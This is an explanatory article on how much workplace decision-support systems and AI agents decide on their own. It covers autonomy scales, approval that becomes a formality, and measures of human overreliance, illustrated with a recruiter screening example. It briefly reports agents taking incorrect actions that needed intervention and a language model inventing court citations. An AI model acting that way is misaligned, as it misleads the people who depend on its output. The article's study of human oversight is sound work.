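# Autonomy in workplace decision-support systems and its effect on reliance and human oversight

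## Decision-support systems at work and who does what

A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide by gathering information, assessing it, recommending an option or carrying one out. The category predates modern AI and includes both spreadsheet formulas that flag overdue invoices and language models that summarise patients' records for doctors. Many newer systems can also act on their own conclusions, and the employer can often choose whether the software waits for a person before acting. That choice largely determines the system's autonomy, which is how much of a decision and its execution the system handles without a person's involvement. It also affects human oversight, the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can intervene.

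In a fully automated decision, nobody considers the individual case before the outcome takes effect. For example, a payment system can block a suspicious card without anyone reviewing the transaction first, although people wrote the rules or trained the model and may check the results later. Decision support keeps a person between the software's output and the outcome. The same screening software can support a decision, when a recruiter reads its recommendations, or automate it, when the software sends the rejection emails itself.

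An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps toward a goal without a person telling it each step, using tools (other software, such as a search engine, a company database or an email account). Trade journalists tend to define agents by their independence. For example, ITPro's *Workers view agents as ‘important teammates’* contrasts agents, which can work autonomously on a worker's behalf, with the earlier "copilot" or "AI assistant". This definition describes what agents can do, which may be much more than an employer lets them do. A coding agent may search a large program, edit a dozen files and run the tests, but it is still decision support if it must then wait for a developer's approval, meaning the permission a system must have before it acts. A system can also make fully automated decisions without being an agent, such as a single line of code that rejects every applicant without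 a driving licence.

### Where workers meet these systems

In hiring, software compares applications with a job description and gives the recruiter a shortlist. In lending, a credit officer receives a risk score and then grants or refuses the loan. Tony Bader, chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, opens the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) with these two cases and a third, a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. All three people approve the final decision, but the software has already determined which options come first and which get little attention.

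Clinical advice shows that people care about the order of work as well as how it is divided. A physician can review a diagnosis from software, or diagnose first and then consult the software. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, reports a study from the journal *JMIR Formative Research* in which 26.7% of participants wanted the doctor to go first and use AI as a second opinion, more than three times the 7.8% who preferred an AI diagnosis that a physician then reviewed. Most participants (62.8%) trusted the physician alone. These preferences do not show which order catches more mistakes.

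Agents have spread furthest into daily work in programming, or at least their use is best measured there. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which covers the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 66% of respondents who use AI use coding agents. They mostly generate code in areas they already know (67%) and look for bugs (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Developers seem to use AI mainly for work where they can catch a mistake before it affects anyone else.

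Outside software, use is more modest and depends heavily on rank. Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study by Gallup and two partner organisations in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that 13% of employees in a Gallup survey of 23,700 US employees used it daily, up from 4% in 2023. None of these figures distinguishes between software that advises and software that acts.

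### Four roles

Workers use a decision-support system to do their jobs. A recruiter, for example, has to fill a post, and on most days that matters more to them than whether the screening software is sound.

The person responsible for oversight has to notice when the system goes wrong and respond. A large bank may give this task to a separate team, but more often it falls to the worker who uses the system. That worker has to divide their time between getting through the queue and questioning the tool that shortens it.

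The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here usually the employer. The software's maker determines which settings exist, but the deployer picks one, which affects how much reviewing there is to do. The deployer also decides how many minutes a reviewer gets and how hard it is to disagree. Some employers might ask for a written justification whenever a worker overrides the system, that is, replaces its decision with their own. Bader argues in the World Economic Forum article that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. He offers no data on how often employers demand this, but the effect is plausible because writing a justification takes more effort than clicking to agree.

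The last role is that of the person affected by the decision, such as an applicant, borrower, patient or employee. This person bears the consequences of a mistake and usually has the least information about how it happened. An employee may not even know that a system was involved. Meyers cites research in which 44% of managers had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools, while only 45% of the organisations surveyed had a formal written policy on AI in performance management. In such a case, the manager is the user, nobody in particular is the overseer, and the deployer may not have made any decision about using the tool.

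### A recruiter and a hundred applications

One example can carry most of the questions that follow. A recruiter has 100 applications for a post and a screening tool that the employer can set in four ways. It can rank the applications. It can recommend which to reject. It can reject applicants unless the recruiter stops it, or it can reject them on its own. (Researchers have built much finer scales of autonomy than this.)

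Suppose the tool judges 80 of the 100 applicants unsuitable and is wrong about five of them. Its accuracy is the same at every setting, but the setting affects whether and how the five mistakes reach the recruiter.

| Setting | What the tool does | If the recruiter does nothing | How one of the five gets a fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Puts all 100 in order | No rejection goes out | The recruiter reads far enough down the list |
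| Recommend | Labels 80 "reject" and waits for approval | No rejection goes out | The recruiter disagrees with the label |
| Reject unless stopped | Queues 80 rejections and sends them at a deadline | All 80 rejections go out | The recruiter finds the case and stops it in time |
| Reject on its own | Sends 80 rejections at once | All 80 have already gone out | The recruiter, or the applicant, reopens the case |

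In the third column, an inattentive recruiter delays the hiring at the first two settings, and somebody will complain. At the other two, inattention causes no delay, and the process looks as if it is running well.

Checking takes considerable work at any setting. With five mistakes among 80 rejections, the recruiter reads an average of 16 files for each mistake. At three minutes a file, reviewing all 80 takes four hours. An employer that bought the tool to save time will be reluctant to pay for those hours, and a recruiter who has just agreed with the tool 15 times in a row has some reason to expect to agree again.

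As the tool does more, the recruiter may check it better, worse or differently. A recruiter who no longer sorts 100 files by hand has time to look closely at the doubtful ones, and might catch most of the tool's mistakes. But a recruiter who no longer reads the files also knows less about who applied, gets less practice at judging applications, and may come to accept the tool's output out of habit. The recruiter could also become worse at catching single mistakes and better at catching systematic ones. For example, someone who reviews a month of rejections could notice that the tool turns down nearly everyone with a career gap, which is hard to see one file at a time. Whether this change improves oversight overall depends on which kind of mistake the tool makes.

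### Why employers' assurances depend on the answer

Employers point to human review when applicants, unions or regulators ask what happens if the software is wrong, and some laws require such review. Workers also rely on it. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a Connext Global survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI in their jobs. To 70% of them, reliable AI meant AI with light human review or dedicated oversight, while only 17% said that AI can run with minimal human involvement.

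The assurance holds only if the review is effective oversight, meaning that the reviewer actually detects and corrects errors and isn't merely present. Bader makes the related point in the World Economic Forum article that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. If the recruiter's name is on all 80 rejections, an auditor can tell that the recruiter approved them, but not whether the recruiter read them. If checking does get worse as the tool does more, the safeguard is weakest at the settings where the applicant needs it most.

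The question is becoming more pressing as employers plan for more autonomy. Meyers cites an August 2026 Deloitte survey of 501 US business and IT leaders. Of these, 61% expected most of their organisations' agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them.

### How much agents do at work, and how often someone must approve

The answer depends a good deal on which of the four roles one asks, and workers describe using agents cautiously. Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026 for *Agents on a leash* (2026). Of these, 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in the site's 2025 annual survey, and 37% used them daily. Over the same period, the share who used only non-autonomous AI tools fell from 37% to 16%. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making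 system changes without approval.

The site traeai reproduces a chart from the same survey that shows the wording behind the autopilot figure. The 36% who answered "never" review all output before an agent changes or opens any file. Another 24% answered "rarely" and stop often to review most of the work. Together these groups make up 60%, slightly less than the headline's 63%. For most of these respondents, then, the agent's role is close to the "recommend" setting in the recruiter's example.

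Meyers summarises the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, in which Notion, Amplify Partners and Vercel collected 1,053 responses from engineers who build AI products. Among teams using agents, 65% let the agents write data only with a person involved, and 25% let them do so with full autonomy. Human approval was the most common control.

Leaders, who speak for the deployer, describe much more freedom for these systems. The professional services firm EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders with Oxford Economics. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% said agents could sign and execute contracts. In a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI can act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need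 to work better*, 2026).

The two sets of survey results don't necessarily conflict, because developers answer for their own workflow, whereas a leader can truthfully answer yes if a single department lets an agent sign contracts. The samples are also far from random. People choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the company advertises mainly through its own channels, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

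It is unclear whether employers are loosening or tightening their controls. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some production changes with automated checks but no human review, or were working to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. A 19-point drop in one month is unlikely to reflect a change in practice alone, especially since the figure combines current practice with plans.

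EconoTimes reports that 99% of the leaders in EY's survey had seen at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year that needed intervention or repair, though EY did not ask how serious these were. Only 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access at once. EY also compared organisations that had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents, 6% of the sample, with the rest. Among those that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of the first group and 62% of the others said they had stopped every such action from taking effect. The controls may explain that gap, or better-run organisations may have both more controls and fewer mishaps. None of the surveys, including EY's, assigned people to different degrees of autonomy, so they can't show how changing the degree of autonomy affects the person checking.

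They also come largely from software work, where checking is comparatively easy. In its annual survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked 14,304 people how far they trust AI output at work. The most common answer, from 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for important work decisions. A developer can test code by running it, but a recruiter has no such test for a rejection, because an applicant who isn't interviewed has no chance to show that the tool was wrong.

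## Degrees of autonomy and how they are measured

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the control of remotely operated vehicles in which a computer handles part of the work. They defined ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the simplified wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which many writers have used since, and matches each level to the nearest setting of the recruiter's tool.

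| Level | What the computer does | Nearest setting of the recruiter's tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Rank |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Rank, if it shows only the top of the list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommend |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Recommend, with approval sending the email |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Reject unless stopped |
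| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reject on its own |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Reject on its own |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reject on its own |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Reject on its own |

From level 6, the computer no longer waits for the person's approval, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. This difference affects oversight because a recruiter who is sent a list of the 80 rejections can reopen one, but may never look at the list if they have to request it.

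The scale leaves out the work done before the options appear. If the tool hid half of each application and then let the recruiter choose freely among all 100 people, it would be at level 2, even though it had limited what the recruiter could know about them.

### Stages, levels and a single degree

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this gap by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the recruiter's case, software acquires information by pulling qualifications out of CVs, analyses it by turning the qualifications into a suitability score, selects an action by marking an applicant for rejection, and carries it out by sending the email. Ruscio (2024) calls such frameworks two-dimensional, as opposed to one-dimensional scales that run from manual work to full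 automation.

The stages are partly independent. A tool can score every applicant without help and leave the choice entirely to the recruiter, or a recruiter can judge every file by hand and let software choose and send the letter.

Researchers combine stage and level into a single measure, the degree of automation, which is the older name for degree of autonomy. In Wickens (2021), *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given at NASA, this degree rises with a later stage, a higher level, or both. If *s* is the latest stage a system automates and *l* is the level at that stage, then system A has a higher degree than system B when *s*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *s*<sub>B</sub> and *l*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *l*<sub>B</sub>, with at least one strictly greater.

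This rule gives an ordinal measure, meaning that it puts systems in order without saying how far apart they are. It also leaves some pairs with no order at all. Wickens illustrates stages and levels with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions, simplified to two stages with two levels each:

| | Assessing the situation (earlier stage) | Deciding what to do (later stage) |
|---|---|---|
| **High level** | Shows only the most threatening aircraft | Makes the decision ("climb") and sometimes executes it |
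| **Low level** | Shows all nearby aircraft | Offers possible actions ("climb or turn left") |

The aid that shows all traffic has the lowest degree of autonomy, and the one that orders a climb has the highest. But the rule cannot rank the aid that shows a single threat against the one that offers two manoeuvres, because the first has the higher level and the second has the later stage. Ranking them would require weighing level against stage, such as by setting how many steps of analysis are worth one step of selection, and nobody has a defensible figure for that.

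The same problem occurs in hiring. One tool might show the recruiter only the ten highest-scoring applicants and suggest nothing. Another might show all 100 files and offer three options for each: reject, telephone or interview. The first tool leaves the recruiter knowing less about the applicants, while the second does more to shape the decision on each one. People could reasonably disagree about which tool is more autonomous, depending on whether they worry more about applicants the recruiter never sees or about recruiters who click the suggested button.

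### Five roles for the user

These older scales do not fit AI agents well, because an agent makes many decisions during one job. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) therefore classify agents into five levels by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, changing only the user's role and keeping the agent's model, tools and instructions the same. The same levels can be applied to the recruiter's tool.

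| Level and user's role | What the user does | The recruiter's tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single tasks | Summarises an application when the recruiter requests it |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's output, can take over | Drafts notes on half the files, which the recruiter rewrites or takes back |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, can pause the agent but may be unable to take over | Sifts all 100, pausing for the recruiter's view on how much a career gap should count |
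| 4. Approver | Resolves obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Sifts all 100 and waits for a signature before sending 80 rejections |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Sifts all 100 and sends the rejections |

The consultant and approver roles are the hardest to tell apart. In the research example, a level 3 agent might ask the user to describe what the final report should contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it.

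Approval is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale but second from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because Feng and colleagues consider the whole job. By the time the approver sees 80 rejections, the agent has chosen how to compare the applicants, read their files and drafted the emails. If the agent had to stop before each of those steps, Feng and colleagues would rate its autonomy as low. Their scale has no separate level for the "reject unless stopped" setting. A recruiter who can cancel a single rejection has more control than an observer, but the rejection goes out if the recruiter does nothing, whereas an approver must agree before it is sent.

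Others have quickly adopted the five-level scheme, but they do not always define its levels the same way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort organisations' own agents by risk, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt them for public offices, but their observer "can intervene", whereas the original observer has only an emergency switch. The labels can also mislead because another scale, covered in Lassiter and Bent's (2026) survey of ways to evaluate agents, *Defining AI Agents*, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI's role rather than the user's. Software that acts as a consultant gives advice on request, whereas a user who acts as a consultant advises software that already leads the work.

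### What a system can do, may do and has the tools to do

A system's capability is how well it can perform a task. Capability can be high even when autonomy is low, as with the coding agent that has to wait for a developer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to employment, where someone fully able to do a task may still need a manager's approval.

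Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil turn the distinction between capability and autonomy into a procedure. Reviewers rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5, and the rating caps the autonomy the company may allow, from A1 to A5. The reviewers then consider the possible harm, who would be accountable and whether anyone could undo the agent's actions, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. The company has used the procedure to limit a highly capable data-engineering agent to less autonomy than it could technically handle.

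Agency is distinct from autonomy and refers to the range of actions open to the system, which depends mainly on its tools and the data it can reach. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Its autonomy is high because nobody directs its daily work, but it can only read outside sources and cannot change any official record. They also describe a "supertool" with low autonomy and a great deal of agency, which can update databases and send formal notices but takes each step only when an official triggers it.

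Safin and Balta argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the fewer ways employers should give it to do damage, because a person has fewer chances to correct it. They sketch this trade-off but don't measure it, though the reasoning seems sound for actions such as payments. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can reverse them. They write that, judged on its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

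Reversibility is a less reliable guide in hiring, because a tool with almost no agency can still do serious harm if people act on its output. A rejection email would fall under external communication, which Hsu and colleagues class as hard to reverse, and that seems right. But they class recommending and prioritising as fully reversible. An employer can re-sort a ranked list, but the recruiter may already have filled the post without reading the application in 95th place.

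### Nominal and actual autonomy

An employer can see a system's nominal autonomy in its settings. Its actual autonomy is how much it decides without anyone exercising judgement, and the two differ when approval becomes a formality. If a recruiter clicks "approve" on 80 recommended rejections without reading them, the "recommend" setting works much like "reject on its own", only more slowly. Most surveys of agents at work record what employers permit or what workers say they do, so they are better evidence of nominal than of actual autonomy.

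Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy before deployment with a method they call assisted evaluation. A tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that passes is at level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, and the agent's level is the one at which it first passes. Running all five rounds can be expensive, so the tester may start from a likely level and work up or down.

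The procedure's score does not separate autonomy from capability, although the paper distinguishes the two. An agent may fail the unaided round because it lacks the skill or because its developers made it wait for permission, and it gets the same score either way. The tester has to check the logs of who did what to find out which. An agent that normally consults its user but carries on when nobody answers would also pass at level 5, although it might behave like a level 3 agent in an office where users reply.

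Hsu and colleagues instead look at evidence from use. They define five tiers, T0 to T4. At T2, the agent carries out a task of several steps and a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and requests help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A deployment qualifies as T2 only if its approval log shows that people take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the deployment is classed as T3, whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. They also suggest occasionally planting incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

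The planted errors are probably the most informative of these, because an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence of careless review. If five of the recruiter's 80 proposed rejections are wrong and the order is random, even a perfect reviewer would find no errors in the first 15 about a third of the time. Speed is ambiguous too, since an experienced recruiter can dismiss some applications in seconds. But if the employer plants ten wrong rejections and the recruiter catches two, that is strong evidence of poor review, though ten cases give only a rough estimate of the catch rate.

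Even a T3 rating may overstate the human oversight in such a deployment. A T3 agent is supposed to flag the cases that need a person, but a tool built for approval presents all 80 rejections in the same way, so nothing directs a recruiter who has stopped reading to the doubtful ones. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-built T4 system, which acts without approval but within limits that software enforces, may be safer than a T3 system overseen by an unreliable person.

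Actual autonomy can also be lower than the settings suggest. When a tool is set to "reject unless stopped", a recruiter who distrusts it may still read every file before the deadline, and the employer then pays for a full review that it thinks it has eliminated.

Even nominal levels are hard to compare between organisations. Zheng and colleagues put software that performs a small task on command at A1, and software that only gives advice one step higher, at A2. Hsu and colleagues put software that only makes suggestions at T0, and software that assists with single actions on command at T1. Because the two scales order advice and action in opposite ways, an employer told that a product is "level 1" learns very little without knowing which scale was used.

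### Whether levels are useful at all

Some researchers would abandon levels altogether. Researchers debated this in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opens with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind frameworks based on levels. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, but wanted to refine the levels and keep them until there was something better.

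Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the idea had had long enough to prove itself after 65 years. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in a meta-analysis co-written by Wickens had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to these four. Across the five, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance in one experiment, worse performance in one and no clear trend in three. They conceded that levels may predict performance in simple laboratory tasks. The five experiments show how little evidence there was for applying the laboratory results to professionals. They cannot show that degree makes no difference in complex work, particularly since the method scores a comparison as zero when its differences are not statistically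 significant, which happens easily in small samples.

Jamieson and Skraaning use examples from industry to question the usefulness of levels of automation. Several airlines wrote policies that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody did. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that levels leave some design questions open, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with an automated system.

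Hiring software may resemble the cockpit more than the laboratory, because an employer can switch on automatic screening questions, ranking, interview scheduling and rejection emails separately. If two recruiters are filling the same post, someone must also decide which one receives the tool's warnings.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the framework against Kaber's criticisms, not Jamieson and Skraaning's, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating the model make it more useful to designers. The two-by-two grid for the collision aid, from the 2021 talk, is one such simplification. Instead of choosing among ten levels, a designer mainly decides whether the aid should only describe the situation or also recommend an action. The prediction is that a higher degree of automation helps more when the system is right and hurts more when it fails. An elaboration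 in the same talk adds transparency, meaning displays that show what the system is doing and why, to reduce the harm when the system fails.

The talk also reports work with 48 participants who had experience of air traffic control, which partly answers the complaint about students. However, those experiments tested failures only in an aid that recommended manoeuvres, and Wickens acknowledges that the comparison with a failing lower-degree aid has not yet been done. The simplified grid doesn't solve the airlines' problem either. A hiring suite that ranks aggressively, recommends nothing and sends its own interview invitations has no single place on it. An employer can describe such a suite accurately by listing what the software does for each function and what happens if nobody responds, but that list won't give a single number to compare with another product's.

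## Trust, reliance and how to tell when reliance is right

Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that a system will perform well, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output or leaving a task to it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do, so a survey of how much workers trust AI is weak evidence of how they treat its recommendations.

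People can rely on a system without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A recruiter with 80 files and an hour left might likewise follow a screening tool they distrust. People can also trust a system without relying on it. A recruiter who thinks well of the tool may still reject its suggestion about an applicant they once worked with. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) names time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence as factors that can separate trust from reliance.

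Still, trust and reliance tend to go together. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and intending to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A manager who surveyed the recruiters about their trust in the system would therefore learn only a little about who tends to click "approve".

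### Misuse, disuse and abuse

For automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse as overreliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the opposite failing, disuse, as under-using an automated aid. For single recommendations, misuse corresponds to following the system when it is wrong (overreliance) and disuse to rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known case of misuse, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up.

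Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance. They noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Suppose an employer sets the screening tool to reject applicants unless the recruiter intervenes, and gives the recruiter 20 minutes to check 80 rejections. With 15 seconds per file, the recruiter will probably miss most of the mistakes. The log would show that the recruiter over-relied on the tool, although the employer's timetable was the cause.

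In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) connected misuse and disuse to users' attitudes and argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning it should match what the automation can do. If a tool correctly assesses 80 of 100 applicants, a recruiter who expects it to get 95 right trusts it too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little.

Calibrated trust isn't enough for good decisions, because a person can know that a tool gets 20 of 100 recommendations wrong without knowing which 20. A recruiter who followed such a tool in a random 80% of cases would, on average, accept 64 of its 80 correct recommendations and reject four of its 20 wrong ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if the recruiter had always followed the tool. Schemmer and colleagues therefore distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If the tool's errors are random, the best policy is to follow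 either the person or the tool, whichever is more accurate on average. A person can improve on that only where they can recognise a pattern in the errors, such as a tendency to mark down candidates with career gaps.

### Two ratios

To measure whether people rely on advice in the right cases, Schemmer and colleagues have them decide first, then see the system's advice, and then make a final decision. Without the initial decision, a researcher cannot tell someone who followed the advice from someone who already agreed with it. The measure leaves out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, and consists of two ratios:

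*R*<sub>AI</sub> (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person was wrong, the system was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the system was right

*R*<sub>self</sub> (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person was right, the system was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the system was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1. A low *R*<sub>AI</sub> indicates underreliance and a low *R*<sub>self</sub> indicates overreliance.

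The figures in this recruiter example are invented, and the tool is less accurate than in the earlier one. Suppose an expert panel has decided which of 100 applicants deserve an interview. The recruiter's initial decision and the tool's recommendation are both right for 60 applicants. Only the tool is right for 20, only the recruiter for 10, and neither for 10. Working alone, the recruiter would get 70 right and the tool 80.

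The recruiter then sees the recommendations and keeps the initial decision wherever the tool agrees with it. Of the 20 cases where only the tool is right, the recruiter switches in 16, so *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 0.8. Of the 10 where only the recruiter is right, the recruiter keeps the initial decision in four, so *R*<sub>self</sub> is 0.4. The total is 60 + 16 + 4 = 80 correct decisions, the same as the tool would have achieved alone. If the recruiter had kept the initial decision in eight of the 10, the total would have been 84.

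The number of correct decisions in this example is 60 + 20*R*<sub>AI</sub> + 10*R*<sub>self</sub>, and it cannot exceed 90 because neither the recruiter nor the tool gets the last 10 right. The recruiter does better than the tool only if they reject more bad recommendations than good ones. This becomes harder as tools improve. In the example, the recruiter must decide correctly in at least 21 of the 30 cases where the two disagree to beat the tool. If the tool alone were right on 28 of those cases and the recruiter alone on two, the recruiter would need at least 29.

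Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the system together outperform each of them working alone. By that standard, 84 correct decisions qualify and 80 do not. The standard is hard to meet. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An employer might also want a reviewer who doesn't improve total accuracy, for example because the reviewer prevents the most harmful mistakes.

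Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised *R*<sub>AI</sub> from 30% to 39%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, while *R*<sub>self</sub> hardly changed (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so reliance can change without a similar change in trust.

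The researchers treat the 72% of cases in which people held firm against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. But without highlighting, people switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28% of cases) as when it was right (30%), so most seem to have kept their initial answer either way. With highlighting, they switched in 31% of cases when the advice was wrong and 39% when it was right, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly better. The task was also unusually hard. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, and participants did little better than chance by themselves.

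Studies should therefore report both ratios, because one can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who received explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people whose explanations only highlighted features of the case. But the people who received examples also stuck with their own answer against wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

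### Why the acceptance rate misleads

An employer can easily count how often a recruiter's final decision matches the tool's recommendation. The table compares this rate with three other measures defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for the recruiter who holds firm in four of the 10 cases and the one who holds firm in eight.

| Measure | Holds firm in 4 of 10 | Holds firm in 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
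| Agreement with the tool, all cases | 92% | 88% |
| Switches to the tool, cases of initial disagreement | 73% | 60% |
| Correct final decisions, cases of initial disagreement | 67% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions, all cases | 80% | 84% |

Employers will find the top two rows the easiest to collect, because filling them in doesn't require knowing the right answers. But these rows are also the least useful for judging the quality of review. A recruiter who switched in only eight of the 20 cases where the tool was right, and in all 10 where it was wrong, would also agree with the tool 88% of the time but make only 68 correct decisions.

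People who follow a tool equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a tool that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows it 70% of the time. The person's decisions could all be correct, if they reject only the wrong recommendations, or just 40% correct, if they reject only right ones. They also show that a person who follows a 90% accurate tool less than 80% of the time will always be less accurate than the tool. A very low acceptance rate can therefore prove that a reviewer is reducing accuracy, but a high rate cannot prove that the reviewer is improving it.

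Researchers have not agreed on what counts as too much reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions in use. By the first, people over-rely when they accept advice more often than the system is right. Both recruiters in the table do this, since they accept 92% and 88% of the advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time. By the second, people over-rely when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. By the third, they over-rely when they accept wrong advice that would overturn a correct initial decision more often than right advice that would fix a mistaken one. Neither recruiter over-relies by the second or third definition.

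Two studies could report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour because they define it differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing it. Another ten used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, which exclude those cases. The recruiter who holds firm in four of 10 cases accepts 16 of the tool's 20 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 80% by the traditional view. The ratios exclude the 10 cases in which the recruiter had already made the same mistake, so the rate is six in 10, or 60%.

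A practical drawback of the ratios is that they require people to make an initial decision before seeing the system's advice. Most of the experiments in the review collected one, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may become attached to their first answer. An employer could have recruiters judge a random sample of applications before seeing the tool's output. This would give a rough estimate of both ratios at modest cost, as long as the employer could also establish the right answers.

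### When nobody knows the right answer

In the example, an expert panel supplied the right answers, but a real employer seldom has them for the applicants it rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues describe further difficulties with language models, whose output can be partly right and whose influence can build up over a long conversation in which the user never simply accepts or rejects a recommendation.

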